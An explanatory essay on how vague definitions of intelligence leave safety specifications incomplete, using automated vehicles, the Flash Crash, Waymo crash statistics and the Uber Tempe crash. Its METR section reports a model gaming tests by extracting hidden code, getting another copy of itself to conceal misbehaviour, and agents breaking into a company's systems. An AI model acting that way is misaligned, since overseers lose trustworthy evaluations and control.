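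At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Some buyers returned, and the price steadied, then recovered. The selling program kept running until about 2:51, following the same rule while the price rose.

There was a separate crisis in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares used systems that paused after a large price movement, so that staff could check for faulty data and decide whether to continue. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but so many withdrew or cut back that sellers of some shares found no real buyers. Trades took place at prices as low as a penny and as high as $100,000, because firms had to keep quoting a price even when they had withdrawn from active trading. The exchange's pause had stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas each firm's pause removed a possible buyer and left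 the sellers in the market.

CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, objected that the fund's order was a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume. That percentage is a weak defence, since the volume includes contracts that traders passed back and forth. The CFTC and SEC staff counted the net sales of investors who were reducing their positions, which came to more than 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. The fund's program accounted for about 35,000 of them, or roughly 40%.

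The high-frequency traders are also hard to blame. *The Flash Crash*, a set of research slides based on records of individual trades, concludes that they did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the previous three days. This is compatible with the regulators' finding that the traders' selling added to the pressure on the price, even though the same behaviour did no such damage on the three quieter days.

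Nobody had designed these programs to work together. Engineering X notes that complex systems often emerge and evolve without a single designer, and that even a few interacting elements can have widespread effects. A line of cars is a simpler example. Suppose each car brakes 20% harder than the one in front, as a driver naturally might after noticing the brake lights slightly late. If the first car slows down at 2 metres per second squared, the second does so at 2.4, so an engineer who tested the rule with only two cars would see no problem. The eighth car has to brake at 7.2, about as hard as many cars can on a dry road. The tenth would have to brake at 10.3, which most cars can't do, so it may well hit the ninth.

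### What a definition has to state

As it stands, the definition "acts appropriately in an uncertain environment" can't be applied to any of these cases. Somebody must state four things before two testers can expect to agree on whether a dynamic system meets such a definition. The table gives an example of each for the automated vehicle.

| What to state | Example for the automated vehicle | How the verdict can change |
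|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Each whole journey, and a year of journeys on the same streets | After one step, the delayed controller with k = 1 looks perfect, and after three it is a metre off on the other side |
| Range of disturbances | People crossing at up to a running pace, side winds up to a stated speed, measurements up to 0.1 seconds late | A controller that is stable with measurements 0.1 seconds late may be unstable if they are 0.2 seconds late |
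| Boundary | The vehicle, its software and its remote operators, but not the traffic lights | If the operators are outside the boundary, a journey that needed their help counts against the vehicle |
| Who else adapts | Drivers behind, who brake in response, and pedestrians, whose habits change over months | A vehicle that does well among recorded pedestrians may do badly among real ones |

Deciding where the system's boundary lies takes more thought for intelligent machines than for ordinary ones. The IEEE Control Systems Society task force noted that conventional control engineers usually receive a finished machine or process and design a separate controller for it. In intelligent control, the controller may not be clearly separate, because the control rules can be built into the machine or process itself. The same steering software can therefore meet a definition of intelligence in one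 vehicle but not in another.

The last item is the hardest to write down, because the other parties may include copies of the machine itself. Suppose an engineer tests the automated vehicle in a city where one car in a thousand runs its software. Nearly all the other drivers are human, and if the vehicle hesitates at a narrow gap, the human usually goes first. Five years later, half the cars in the city may run the same software. Two of them can then meet at the gap and each wait for the other to go, while a queue builds up behind them. The engineer's results from the first year no longer apply, even though the software hasn't changed.

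## Is a more intelligent system a safer one?

Even if an engineer states the time horizon, the disturbances, the boundary and who else adapts, the definition of intelligence may take no account of harm. Most definitions measure how well a system achieves a goal that somebody else supplied. Albus left the criterion of success to a machine's designers and operators, and Legg and Hutter left it to whoever writes the rewards. A more intelligent system may well hurt fewer people if its goal includes not hurting them. Otherwise, more intelligence may make no difference or may increase the harm.

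### Machines with fixed objectives

*What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a 2022 Quanta Magazine column by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's definition of intelligence, which most people working on AI alignment share. Roughly speaking, an entity is intelligent if it chooses actions likely to achieve its objectives, given what it has perceived. The definition does not require the objectives to be good. In Russell's view, a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly are enough to cause a catastrophe.

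Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network, with rewards for speed and penalties for front-bumper collisions. The robot learned to drive backwards. This met the objective he wrote but not the one he intended, and a less capable learner might never have discovered it.

A developer could make a similar mistake with the automated vehicle. Emergency braking often accompanies a near miss, so she might penalise it to make the vehicle drive more carefully. The vehicle could avoid some penalties by slowing down earlier, and others by not braking hard when somebody steps into the road.

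One proposed remedy is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches people and infers what they are trying to achieve, so no one has to write down the objective. Researchers have used the technique to train machines to play video games, but Mitchell doubts that it will soon work for ideas such as kindness, which depend far more on context. People also act against their own values. A vehicle that learned from ordinary drivers would have to work out whether they speed past schools because they think it is acceptable or because they are not paying attention.

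### Prediction and steering

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines intelligence by the work it does, as one might define an engine by the motion it produces. The supplement divides this work into prediction, or anticipating what will happen, and steering, or bringing about some outcomes instead of others.

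Predictions can be judged fairly objectively. Suppose a man at the kerb steps into the road in 20% of similar scenes, and a predictor's score is the probability it gave to what then happened. A predictor that correctly reported 20% every time would average 0.68, while one that always reported 0% would average 0.8, so this scoring rule rewards overconfidence.

If the score is the natural logarithm of that probability, the honest predictor averages −0.50, and one that reports 1% averages −0.93. A predictor that reports 0% scores minus infinity the first time somebody steps out. The logarithm also gives the same total whether the tester asks about the man and the weather in one question or in two. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that good predictors with the same information will tend to agree, because there is only one reality to predict.

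Steering has no such standard, because two skilled agents may want different things. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from decision theory. Roughly, it shows that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Observations can correct the probabilities, but the theorem doesn't determine what the utility function should be.

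Two vehicles can therefore make the same prediction about the man at the kerb and act differently. Suppose both calculate a 2% probability that he will step out and be hit if they drive on, and stopping for him would take 20 seconds. The first vehicle's designers counted a collision as equal to 500 seconds of delay, so the expected penalty for driving on is 10 seconds. That is less than the delay from stopping, so the vehicle continues. The second vehicle's designers counted a collision as a million seconds, which makes the expected penalty 20,000 seconds, so that vehicle stops.

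Better prediction would make the first vehicle safer. It stops whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 4%, so if it could tell exactly who was about to step out, it would stop for all of them. But if its designers had counted a collision as only 10 seconds of delay, it would drive on even when it was certain to hit somebody, and no improvement in its predictions would change that.

### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

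The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle accompany almost any final goal. His best-known example is a machine that is far more intelligent than people and whose only goal is to make paper clips. He argues that such a machine would seek to survive and acquire resources, because both help with nearly any goal. In his argument, it would eventually use up what people need to live, so giving a machine with this goal more intelligence would make the outcome worse.

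The strongest objection is that intelligence and goals may not be separable. In Quanta Magazine, Mitchell argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence to which a goal can be added later. Human intelligence is closely connected to people's values, their sense of self and their social surroundings. She also says the belief in a separable intelligence has led to many failed predictions in the history of AI. She expects a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals through a social and cultural upbringing, as people do.

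In Yudkowsky and Soares's account of steering, training an AI to be more capable improves its predictions because errors can be corrected against what actually happens. No comparable correction moves its goals towards what people consider good. A machine could acquire its goals through an upbringing and still end up with harmful ones. Even among humans, whose intelligence and values are closely connected, two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out.

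The reply succeeds if the objection is that such combinations are impossible, since Bostrom claims only that they could exist. Mitchell has a stronger case about what is likely. A machine that learned from people might pick up many of their values along with their knowledge, though her evidence comes from humans and may not carry over to machines. Like Mitchell, Yudkowsky and Soares think that designers cannot simply insert the goal they want, because no simple score measures how far an AI is aiming at it. They also accept that real systems do not have separate modules for prediction and steering. For example, a machine built only to predict would still have to plan its experiments.

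If an engineer raised the automated vehicle's penalty for a collision from 500 seconds to a million, the vehicle would treat pedestrians differently, but its predictions would stay the same.

If the definition of intelligence included safety, so that a harmful action never counted as intelligent, a more intelligent system would be safer by definition. But engineers would need another word for the competence of a machine that does harm skilfully, and they would still have to measure it, because it affects how much harm the machine can do.

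### Pricing harm and forbidding it

Suppose a developer has two driving policies for the vehicle, and a run succeeds if the passenger arrives on time. Policy A succeeds in 99% of runs and injures somebody in 1 of every 100. Policy B succeeds in 95% and injures somebody in 1 of every 100,000. A tester who counts only successes will rank A first. If she watches 100 runs of A, she has a 37% chance of seeing no injury.

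The developer can put a price on harm. If a success earns 1 point and an injury loses c points, then

score = P(success) − c·P(injury)

The two scores are equal when 0.99 − 0.01c = 0.95 − 0.00001c, which gives c ≈ 4.

| Price of one injury, in successes | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.950 | A |
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.950 | A |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.950 | B |
| 100 | −0.010 | 0.949 | B |

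Over a million runs, A brings 40,000 more passengers to their destinations on time than B does, and injures 9,990 more people. Anyone who thinks an injury is worse than about four late arrivals should choose B, so the developer hardly needs to know exactly how much weight to give an injury. She would need a more exact weight to choose between B and a third policy, C, that succeeds in 94% of runs and injures somebody in one run per million. B ranks above C unless an injury outweighs about 1,100 successes, and reasonable people could disagree about whether an injury should count for that much.

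The other method is to set a limit on harm. The developer might allow only policies that injure somebody in at most 1 of 10,000 runs and choose the most successful of those. This limit excludes A, so the developer would choose B.

With a penalty of 10 or more, the penalty and the constraint select the same policy from A and B, but their choices can differ when the benefits grow. Suppose the vehicle carries parcels, each on-time delivery earns 1 point, and each injury subtracts 10. With one parcel per run, B ranks first. With ten, A scores 9.8 and B scores 9.5, so A ranks first, although it is no less dangerous than before. The constraint still excludes A however many parcels it carries, whereas under a penalty enough deliveries can offset any number of injuries.

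A constraint has weaknesses too. It ignores differences in harm below the limit, so it would rank a policy that succeeds in 96% of runs and injures somebody in 9 of 100,000 above policy B, which injures far fewer people. Setting the limit at zero would exclude B and C as well, and might leave only a vehicle that never moves. A developer can avoid the first problem by combining the two methods, setting a limit that no policy may exceed and penalizing any harm below it.

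Engineers define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, which implies a level of risk that no benefit to the operator can justify. A constraint fits this definition better than a penalty does, but somebody still has to identify the right harm. If the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner had forbidden front-bumper collisions instead of penalising them, the robot could still have satisfied the rule by driving backwards.

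### How METR scored cheating

The choice of success criterion can also change how capable a machine appears. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

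| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks measure reliably |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the first two intervals overlap. Even so, the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, though all three come from the same model and set of attempts. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks may affect how often a model cheats.

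The right criterion depends on what the reader wants to learn from the result. A company that needs working software should count cheating as failure. Someone assessing how much damage the model could do should examine the cheating itself, since finding hidden source code takes skill that a score of zero would not reflect. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

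A more capable model with fewer recorded incidents of misbehaviour would not necessarily be safer. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less visibly, METR could become more concerned, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve METR's post, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

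### Crashes per mile

When a machine's goal includes avoiding harm and its environment is limited, competence can reduce accidents. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the most detailed public record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crash rates with human crash rates calculated from police reports and state mileage data, matched to the same types of vehicle, road and location.

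In this peer-reviewed study, Waymo's vehicles had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists were also significantly less frequent. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent.

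Waymo supplied the mileage itself, so an independent check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used state police records and about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. During those years, companies had to report even trivial contacts involving their automated vehicles, whereas human drivers often reported nothing. The researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 Waymo crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. These judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

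The injury figures require more caution because 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles were empty, leaving fewer people who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates this effect using driverless crashes from several companies. Someone was injured in 28% of these crashes, and in 44% of those where the driverless vehicle was occupied, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Empty vehicles therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity, but they do not explain why Waymo vehicles crash less often.

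Rare events are harder to compare. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but at the human rate only about one would be expected in 50 million miles. They counted one crash with a pedestrian, too few to show a difference, and three with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers but with a very wide margin of error. On its website, Waymo reports more favourable results from a larger sample. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it gives 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists. These are the company's own figures, and the peer-reviewed study covers only about a fifth of that distance.

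Neither study shows how much of the reduction comes from intelligence in any of the senses discussed so far. Some of the human drivers were drunk, distracted or aggressive, and a computer has an advantage over them even if it predicts no better than an attentive person. Waymo's driverless vehicles also stayed off motorways during the period Teoh and colleagues studied, and the researchers excluded motorway crashes and mileage for human drivers too. But they could not match the two groups by time of day or restrict the human figures to the exact streets where Waymo operated. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), which first appeared on the company's blog, describes two newer studies of how time and location affect crash risk. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted both studies.

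Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than that of human drivers does not by itself make a service safe. Their result may not apply to Waymo in new cities, or to other companies. Waymo was the only company whose published mileage allowed the researchers to calculate crash rates. Cruise, a Waymo competitor, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its vehicles dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

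The comparison also depends on which miles a city counts. Suppose driverless taxis travel one mile empty for every mile with a passenger. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, they have 2.56 crashes per million miles driven with a passenger, which is 37% below the human rate instead of 68%. If the taxis replace bus journeys as well as car journeys, total crashes in the city could rise.

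## How does a vague definition leave a safety specification incomplete?

Suppose a city licenses driverless taxis on condition that they "drive intelligently near pedestrians". The developer still has to decide what a taxi should do when somebody steps out between parked cars, or pushes a bicycle across a fast road at night. If she doesn't, the taxi will still do something, which may not be what the city expected. The difference between the behaviour people intend and the behaviour they specify is called the semantic gap. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) attributes it to three causes.

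### Three causes of the semantic gap

One cause of an incomplete specification is that the machine works in an open environment, such as a city street, whose features nobody can list in advance. Another is that the machine itself is hard to predict. Developers train much of a vehicle's software on examples instead of programming it rule by rule. Burton and colleagues describe how such software might give an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it might give 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. Developers who train software this way don't have to write down how to recognise a pedestrian, but they then have to show that it has learned to do so without written rules to check it against.

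The remaining cause is that the machine takes over decisions people used to make. If an obstacle blocks the lane, a human driver may cross the solid center line to pass it. This can break traffic law, but other drivers often expect it, and a vehicle that stopped instead might get hit from behind. As long as a person was driving, nobody had to write down when crossing the line was acceptable.

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about the goals of autonomous systems, which people can often define only partly or implicitly. A person driving from York to London uses their understanding of the world to fill in the details on the way, but a machine has to fill them in without that understanding.

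Habli, a co-author of both papers, also uses the term under-specificity for the gap between what people want from an AI system and the concrete specification its developers work from. He is concerned with how this gap affects risk assessment. The instruction "classify traffic signs in all weather conditions" gives an engineer little help in predicting how often the software will cause harm. A specific hazard, such as misreading a "slow down" sign in fog, is easier to assess. The engineer can decide how thick the fog should be, collect foggy images, and count the errors.

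The gap also occurs outside transport. AI Clinician, an advisory program for treating sepsis in intensive care, recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors want it to help cure the patient. Its developers gave it the narrower task of choosing actions likely to move the patient towards higher-scoring states, based on 48 variables and ignoring the patient's history. Some fluid losses are never recorded electronically, so, as Burton and colleagues note, the program might recommend more fluid when a doctor could tell that the patient already had too much.

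Developers can narrow the gap by limiting what the machine must do on its own. They can restrict a taxi to a few mapped districts, use learned software only for limited tasks and check its output against other sensors, or have a person supervise. Each measure has drawbacks, such as journeys the taxi can't make or extra components. Supervision also depends on the person staying alert while nothing happens.

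### What is the specification for a pedestrian?

Even a requirement much narrower than "drive intelligently" can be impossible to specify fully. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?"

Two trial rules for identifying pedestrians leave many objects undecided. Under the first rule, an upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all suitably connected, is very probably a pedestrian. Under the second, an object more than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall is very probably not a pedestrian. The first rule misses a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm, and anyone whose head is behind a sign. Neither rule settles whether the wheelchair user or a postbox is a pedestrian. The first rule also relies on words such as "leg" and "head", which are no easier to define for a camera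 than "pedestrian" is.

Developers therefore supply labelled images and let the software learn from them. Salay and Czarnecki argue that such a training set cannot adequately replace a specification, which covers every possible input, including those nobody has seen. Like the list of 100 temperatures for the heating controller, a training set gives the right answer only for the examples in it. The learned software will produce some answer for a new image, but the training set doesn't determine whether that answer is right.

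The training set may also not represent the street well. Dangerous situations are usually rare, so they may hardly appear in it. If one image in 10,000 shows somebody pushing a bicycle across a road, a million images include about 100 that do. Software that got all 100 wrong and everything else right would still be 99.99% accurate. The software may also learn accidental features of the images, such as the weather on the days the developer collected them, and the street may change afterwards.

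Salay and Czarnecki estimated how the lack of a specification affects the software-checking methods recommended in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions. They gave more weight to the methods that the standard recommends strongly. By their estimate, only about half of the verification and testing methods still apply without a specification, even if engineers can understand how the software works. The estimate doesn't measure how much safety each method provides.

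One proposal is to write down as much of the specification as possible. For example, moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right in an image should not change the classification. This condition applies to every image, so testers can check it on images that nobody has labelled. Developers can also use facts about the surroundings. A human figure in a shop window, for instance, is probably a mannequin.

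Another option is to replace the requirement with one that engineers can specify. They can't fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but they can specify "detect all obstacles within 10 metres", which includes pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki would have developers program such a function in the ordinary way and reserve machine learning for what they can't specify. But a vehicle that brakes for every obstacle will also brake for plastic bags. It may also need to know which obstacles are people to predict where they will go.

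### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 assumes that the safety requirements are complete. If they are not, a vehicle can hit someone even though every part worked as designed. This risk falls under ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

Under this approach, engineers look for the limitations of sensors and algorithms, for foreseeable misuse, and for situations that turn either into a hazard. The draft standard that Salay and Czarnecki described in 2018 suggested classes of limitation from which engineers could build test scenarios for the whole vehicle. Suppose low sun dazzles the camera, although no part is broken. The engineers might test a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses the road with the sun behind her, and find that the vehicle detects her too late. They could then remove the hazard by requiring the vehicle to slow down whenever the camera is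 dazzled.

Unlike ISO 26262, the draft did not set requirements for developing the software. McDermid and colleagues write that SOTIF addresses some of the difficulties of partly defined goals, but that standards of this type mostly set goals and describe assessment methods in broad terms. Engineers still have to identify conditions such as low sun and decide how many pedestrians the vehicle may detect late.

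### What the Tempe software expected of pedestrians

The Tempe crash, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle, was this kind of harm. The vehicle's driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 20 months. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), details what the designers had specified.

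The software classified each object, then predicted its path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along the lane. The software gave objects classed as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to a pedestrian away from a marked crossing. It could still predict that she would cross, but only from her observed movement and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, because each change of class erased an object's earlier positions.

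The table shows how the software classified the woman. The first detection came from radar, and the later classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the test vehicle |
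| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

The software detected the pedestrian when the vehicle was about 107 metres away, and it never lost track of her for long. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it could not assign the goal of walking across the road to anything else. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency.

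The specification for emergencies was also incomplete. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. The software then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, in case the alarm was false. After that second, if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision, the software braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle only gradually. The engineers had specified hard braking only to prevent collisions, not to make unavoidable ones less severe. The vehicle was travelling at 63 km/h just before it hit the pedestrian.

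The limit on how quickly braking could increase also mattered. Braking that starts at zero and grows by 5 m/s² per second slows a vehicle by only 3.6 m/s, or 13 km/h, in 1.2 seconds. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have roughly doubled the reduction in speed.

### What Uber had left out as an organisation

Uber knew that people might cross this route away from the marked crossings. Its test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported meeting people who did this. The company's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them. Uber had therefore included the hazard in the instructions for its staff but not in the specification for its software, so the unpredictability of city streets is a poor explanation for the missing goal.

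The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while she streamed a television show on her phone. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman who was hit and start responding in time to prevent the collision.

But the NTSB also found that people are very poor at monitoring automation, especially when it seldom fails. "The operator will intervene" was in effect a requirement on a person, and Uber had evidence that operators did not always meet it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rules on phone use. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it reduced each vehicle's crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more vehicles.

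Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system because its radar might interfere with Uber's, and Uber's own software did not fully replace it. The company had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to a poor safety culture. It also listed the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

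The omissions in the specification and in the organisation are connected. An organisation with a proper procedure for assessing risks would probably have asked how the software handled people crossing the road away from a marked crossing. It could also have checked the assumption that operators were attentive against its own disciplinary records. Either the specification or the staffing might then have changed before anyone died.

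After the crash, Uber changed its software to include crossing the road away from a marked crossing among a pedestrian's possible goals, keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and allow hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, describes a simulation run by Uber in which the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The revised software also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

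### Turning "drives intelligently" into a distance

"Drives intelligently behind other cars" is as vague as the city's condition for its taxis, but engineers have turned part of it into a rule that a tester can apply to a recording. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a set of driving rules that includes a minimum distance between two cars in the same lane. The rear car should stay far enough back to stop in time even if the front car brakes as hard as it can. Planning for this worst case means the rear car doesn't have to guess what the driver in front intends, as *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out.

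The minimum distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols mean the following:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, and v_f the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the response time, the longest the rear car may take to start braking.
- a is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
- b_r is the braking that the rear car can be relied on to apply after that.
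- b_f is the hardest braking that the front car can manage.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, the maximum acceleration is 3 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 metres and reaches 23 m/s. It then needs 23²/8 = 66.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres.

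*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the rule leaves the rear car's behaviour during the response time open, so the calculation has to include the worst possibility. In that case, the rear car speeds up just as the car in front brakes, though this will rarely happen. The table shows how the distance changes when the engineer alters one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
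|---|---|
| As above | 62.6 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 40.6 m |
| Response time is 0.5 seconds instead of 1 | 43.2 m |
| Rear car does not accelerate during the response time | 45.0 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 54.3 m |

Two testers who watch one vehicle follow another at 50 metres can now agree on whether it kept a safe distance, provided they use the same numbers. If one assumes the following vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and the other assumes 6 m/s², the first will call the distance unsafe and the second safe.

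A claim that the vehicle is safe therefore depends on how hard it can actually brake. Suppose the developer assumes 6 m/s² and sets the distance at 40.6 metres, but worn brakes allow only 4 m/s². In the worst case, the vehicle will hit the stationary car in front at about 13 m/s, or 48 km/h, even though its software kept exactly the specified distance.

Developers are also under pressure to choose optimistic numbers. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps 62.6 metres behind the next, a lane can carry about 1,070 cars an hour at 20 m/s. At 40.6 metres, it can carry about 1,580. The shorter distance is also close to the two-second gap driving instructors commonly recommend, so other drivers are less likely to cut in. A developer who wants the vehicle to fit into ordinary traffic will find it hard to assume gentle braking.

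### What the rule leaves out

RSS defines a situation as dangerous when the distance becomes too short, and it prescribes a "proper response". If a van cuts in 30 metres ahead, the vehicle did not cause the danger, but it has to start braking within the response time. RSS also has rules for sideways distance and for cars that approach each other head-on, where both have to brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for the same-direction and head-on rules.

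The distance rule still omits much of what people might mean by driving intelligently behind other cars. A vehicle can satisfy it while staying 500 metres behind everyone or never letting anybody merge. The rule also assumes that the front car can stop only by braking. If that car hits a broken-down lorry and stops almost at once, the safe distance rises by the 25 metres the car would have needed to brake, to 87.6 metres.

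The formula also needs accurate measurements. If the front car is travelling at 15 m/s but the vehicle's software measures 20, the calculated distance will be about 11 metres too short. In Tempe, the software could not determine the woman's speed when lidar first detected her. A rule about distances does little good if the software restarts its measurements every time it reclassifies an object.

A deeper objection is that RSS aims to ensure only that a vehicle never causes a collision, not that it is never in one. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) defends this aim by arguing that no vehicle can guarantee absolute safety in public traffic by its own behaviour. A vehicle that tried to avoid every situation in which someone else might hit it could hardly move. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous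 Vehicle Validation* (2019) adds that there would be no collisions if all road users followed the rules. But some drivers are reckless, and the engineers' definition of safety covers harm whoever is to blame.

RSS can also assign responsibility badly. It holds a vehicle responsible for a collision if the vehicle departed from the proper response. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that such a departure may benefit other road users. For example, a vehicle that should brake in its lane might instead swerve onto an empty verge, so that a lorry close behind has room to stop. If the lorry then hit something else, the swerve would count against the vehicle, even though it had made a worse collision less likely.

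*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) identifies measurement delays as a further problem, because two cars may record different times for when a situation became dangerous. Suppose one car's data put that moment at 10.0 seconds and the other's at 10.2, and the rear car started braking at 11.1. With a response time of 1 second, the rear car braked too late by the first car's data but in time by the second's.

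Uber's earlier record shows how much a rule based on responsibility can miss. Between September 2016 and March 2018, before the fatal crash, its test vehicles were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The RSS distance rule normally makes the rear driver responsible for keeping a safe gap, so the test vehicles could have complied in all 25 cases. The NTSB's figures do not show how many of these crashes followed unnecessary braking. A developer who wants to discourage such braking needs a separate requirement, such as a limit on how often the vehicle may brake hard with nothing in its path. She also has to make sure the vehicle doesn't meet this limit by failing to brake for people.

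## What can be verified about a system that learns and acts in an open environment?

A tester can use a formula for the safe following distance to judge one recorded drive, but an engineer approving the vehicle needs to know about future drives. She can try to prove that the vehicle will always keep a safe distance, or estimate from past driving how often it will fail to. She can also add a device that takes over when the vehicle is about to fail. A proof supports the strongest conclusion but requires the most exact definitions.

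### A proof about one variable

Suppose a vehicle must never be more than 1 metre from the centre of its lane. Let x be its distance from the centre in metres, positive to the right. The steering controller moves the vehicle back at a speed proportional to x, while the wind pushes it sideways:

dx/dt = −k·x + w

Here k is the strength of the correction, 0.5 per second, and w is the sideways speed that the wind adds, never more than 0.2 m/s in either direction.

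When there is no wind, the engineer can show that the vehicle returns to the centre without calculating its path. She chooses a quantity that is zero at the centre and positive everywhere else, such as V = x², and works out how it changes:

dV/dt = 2x·dx/dt = −2k·x² = −x²

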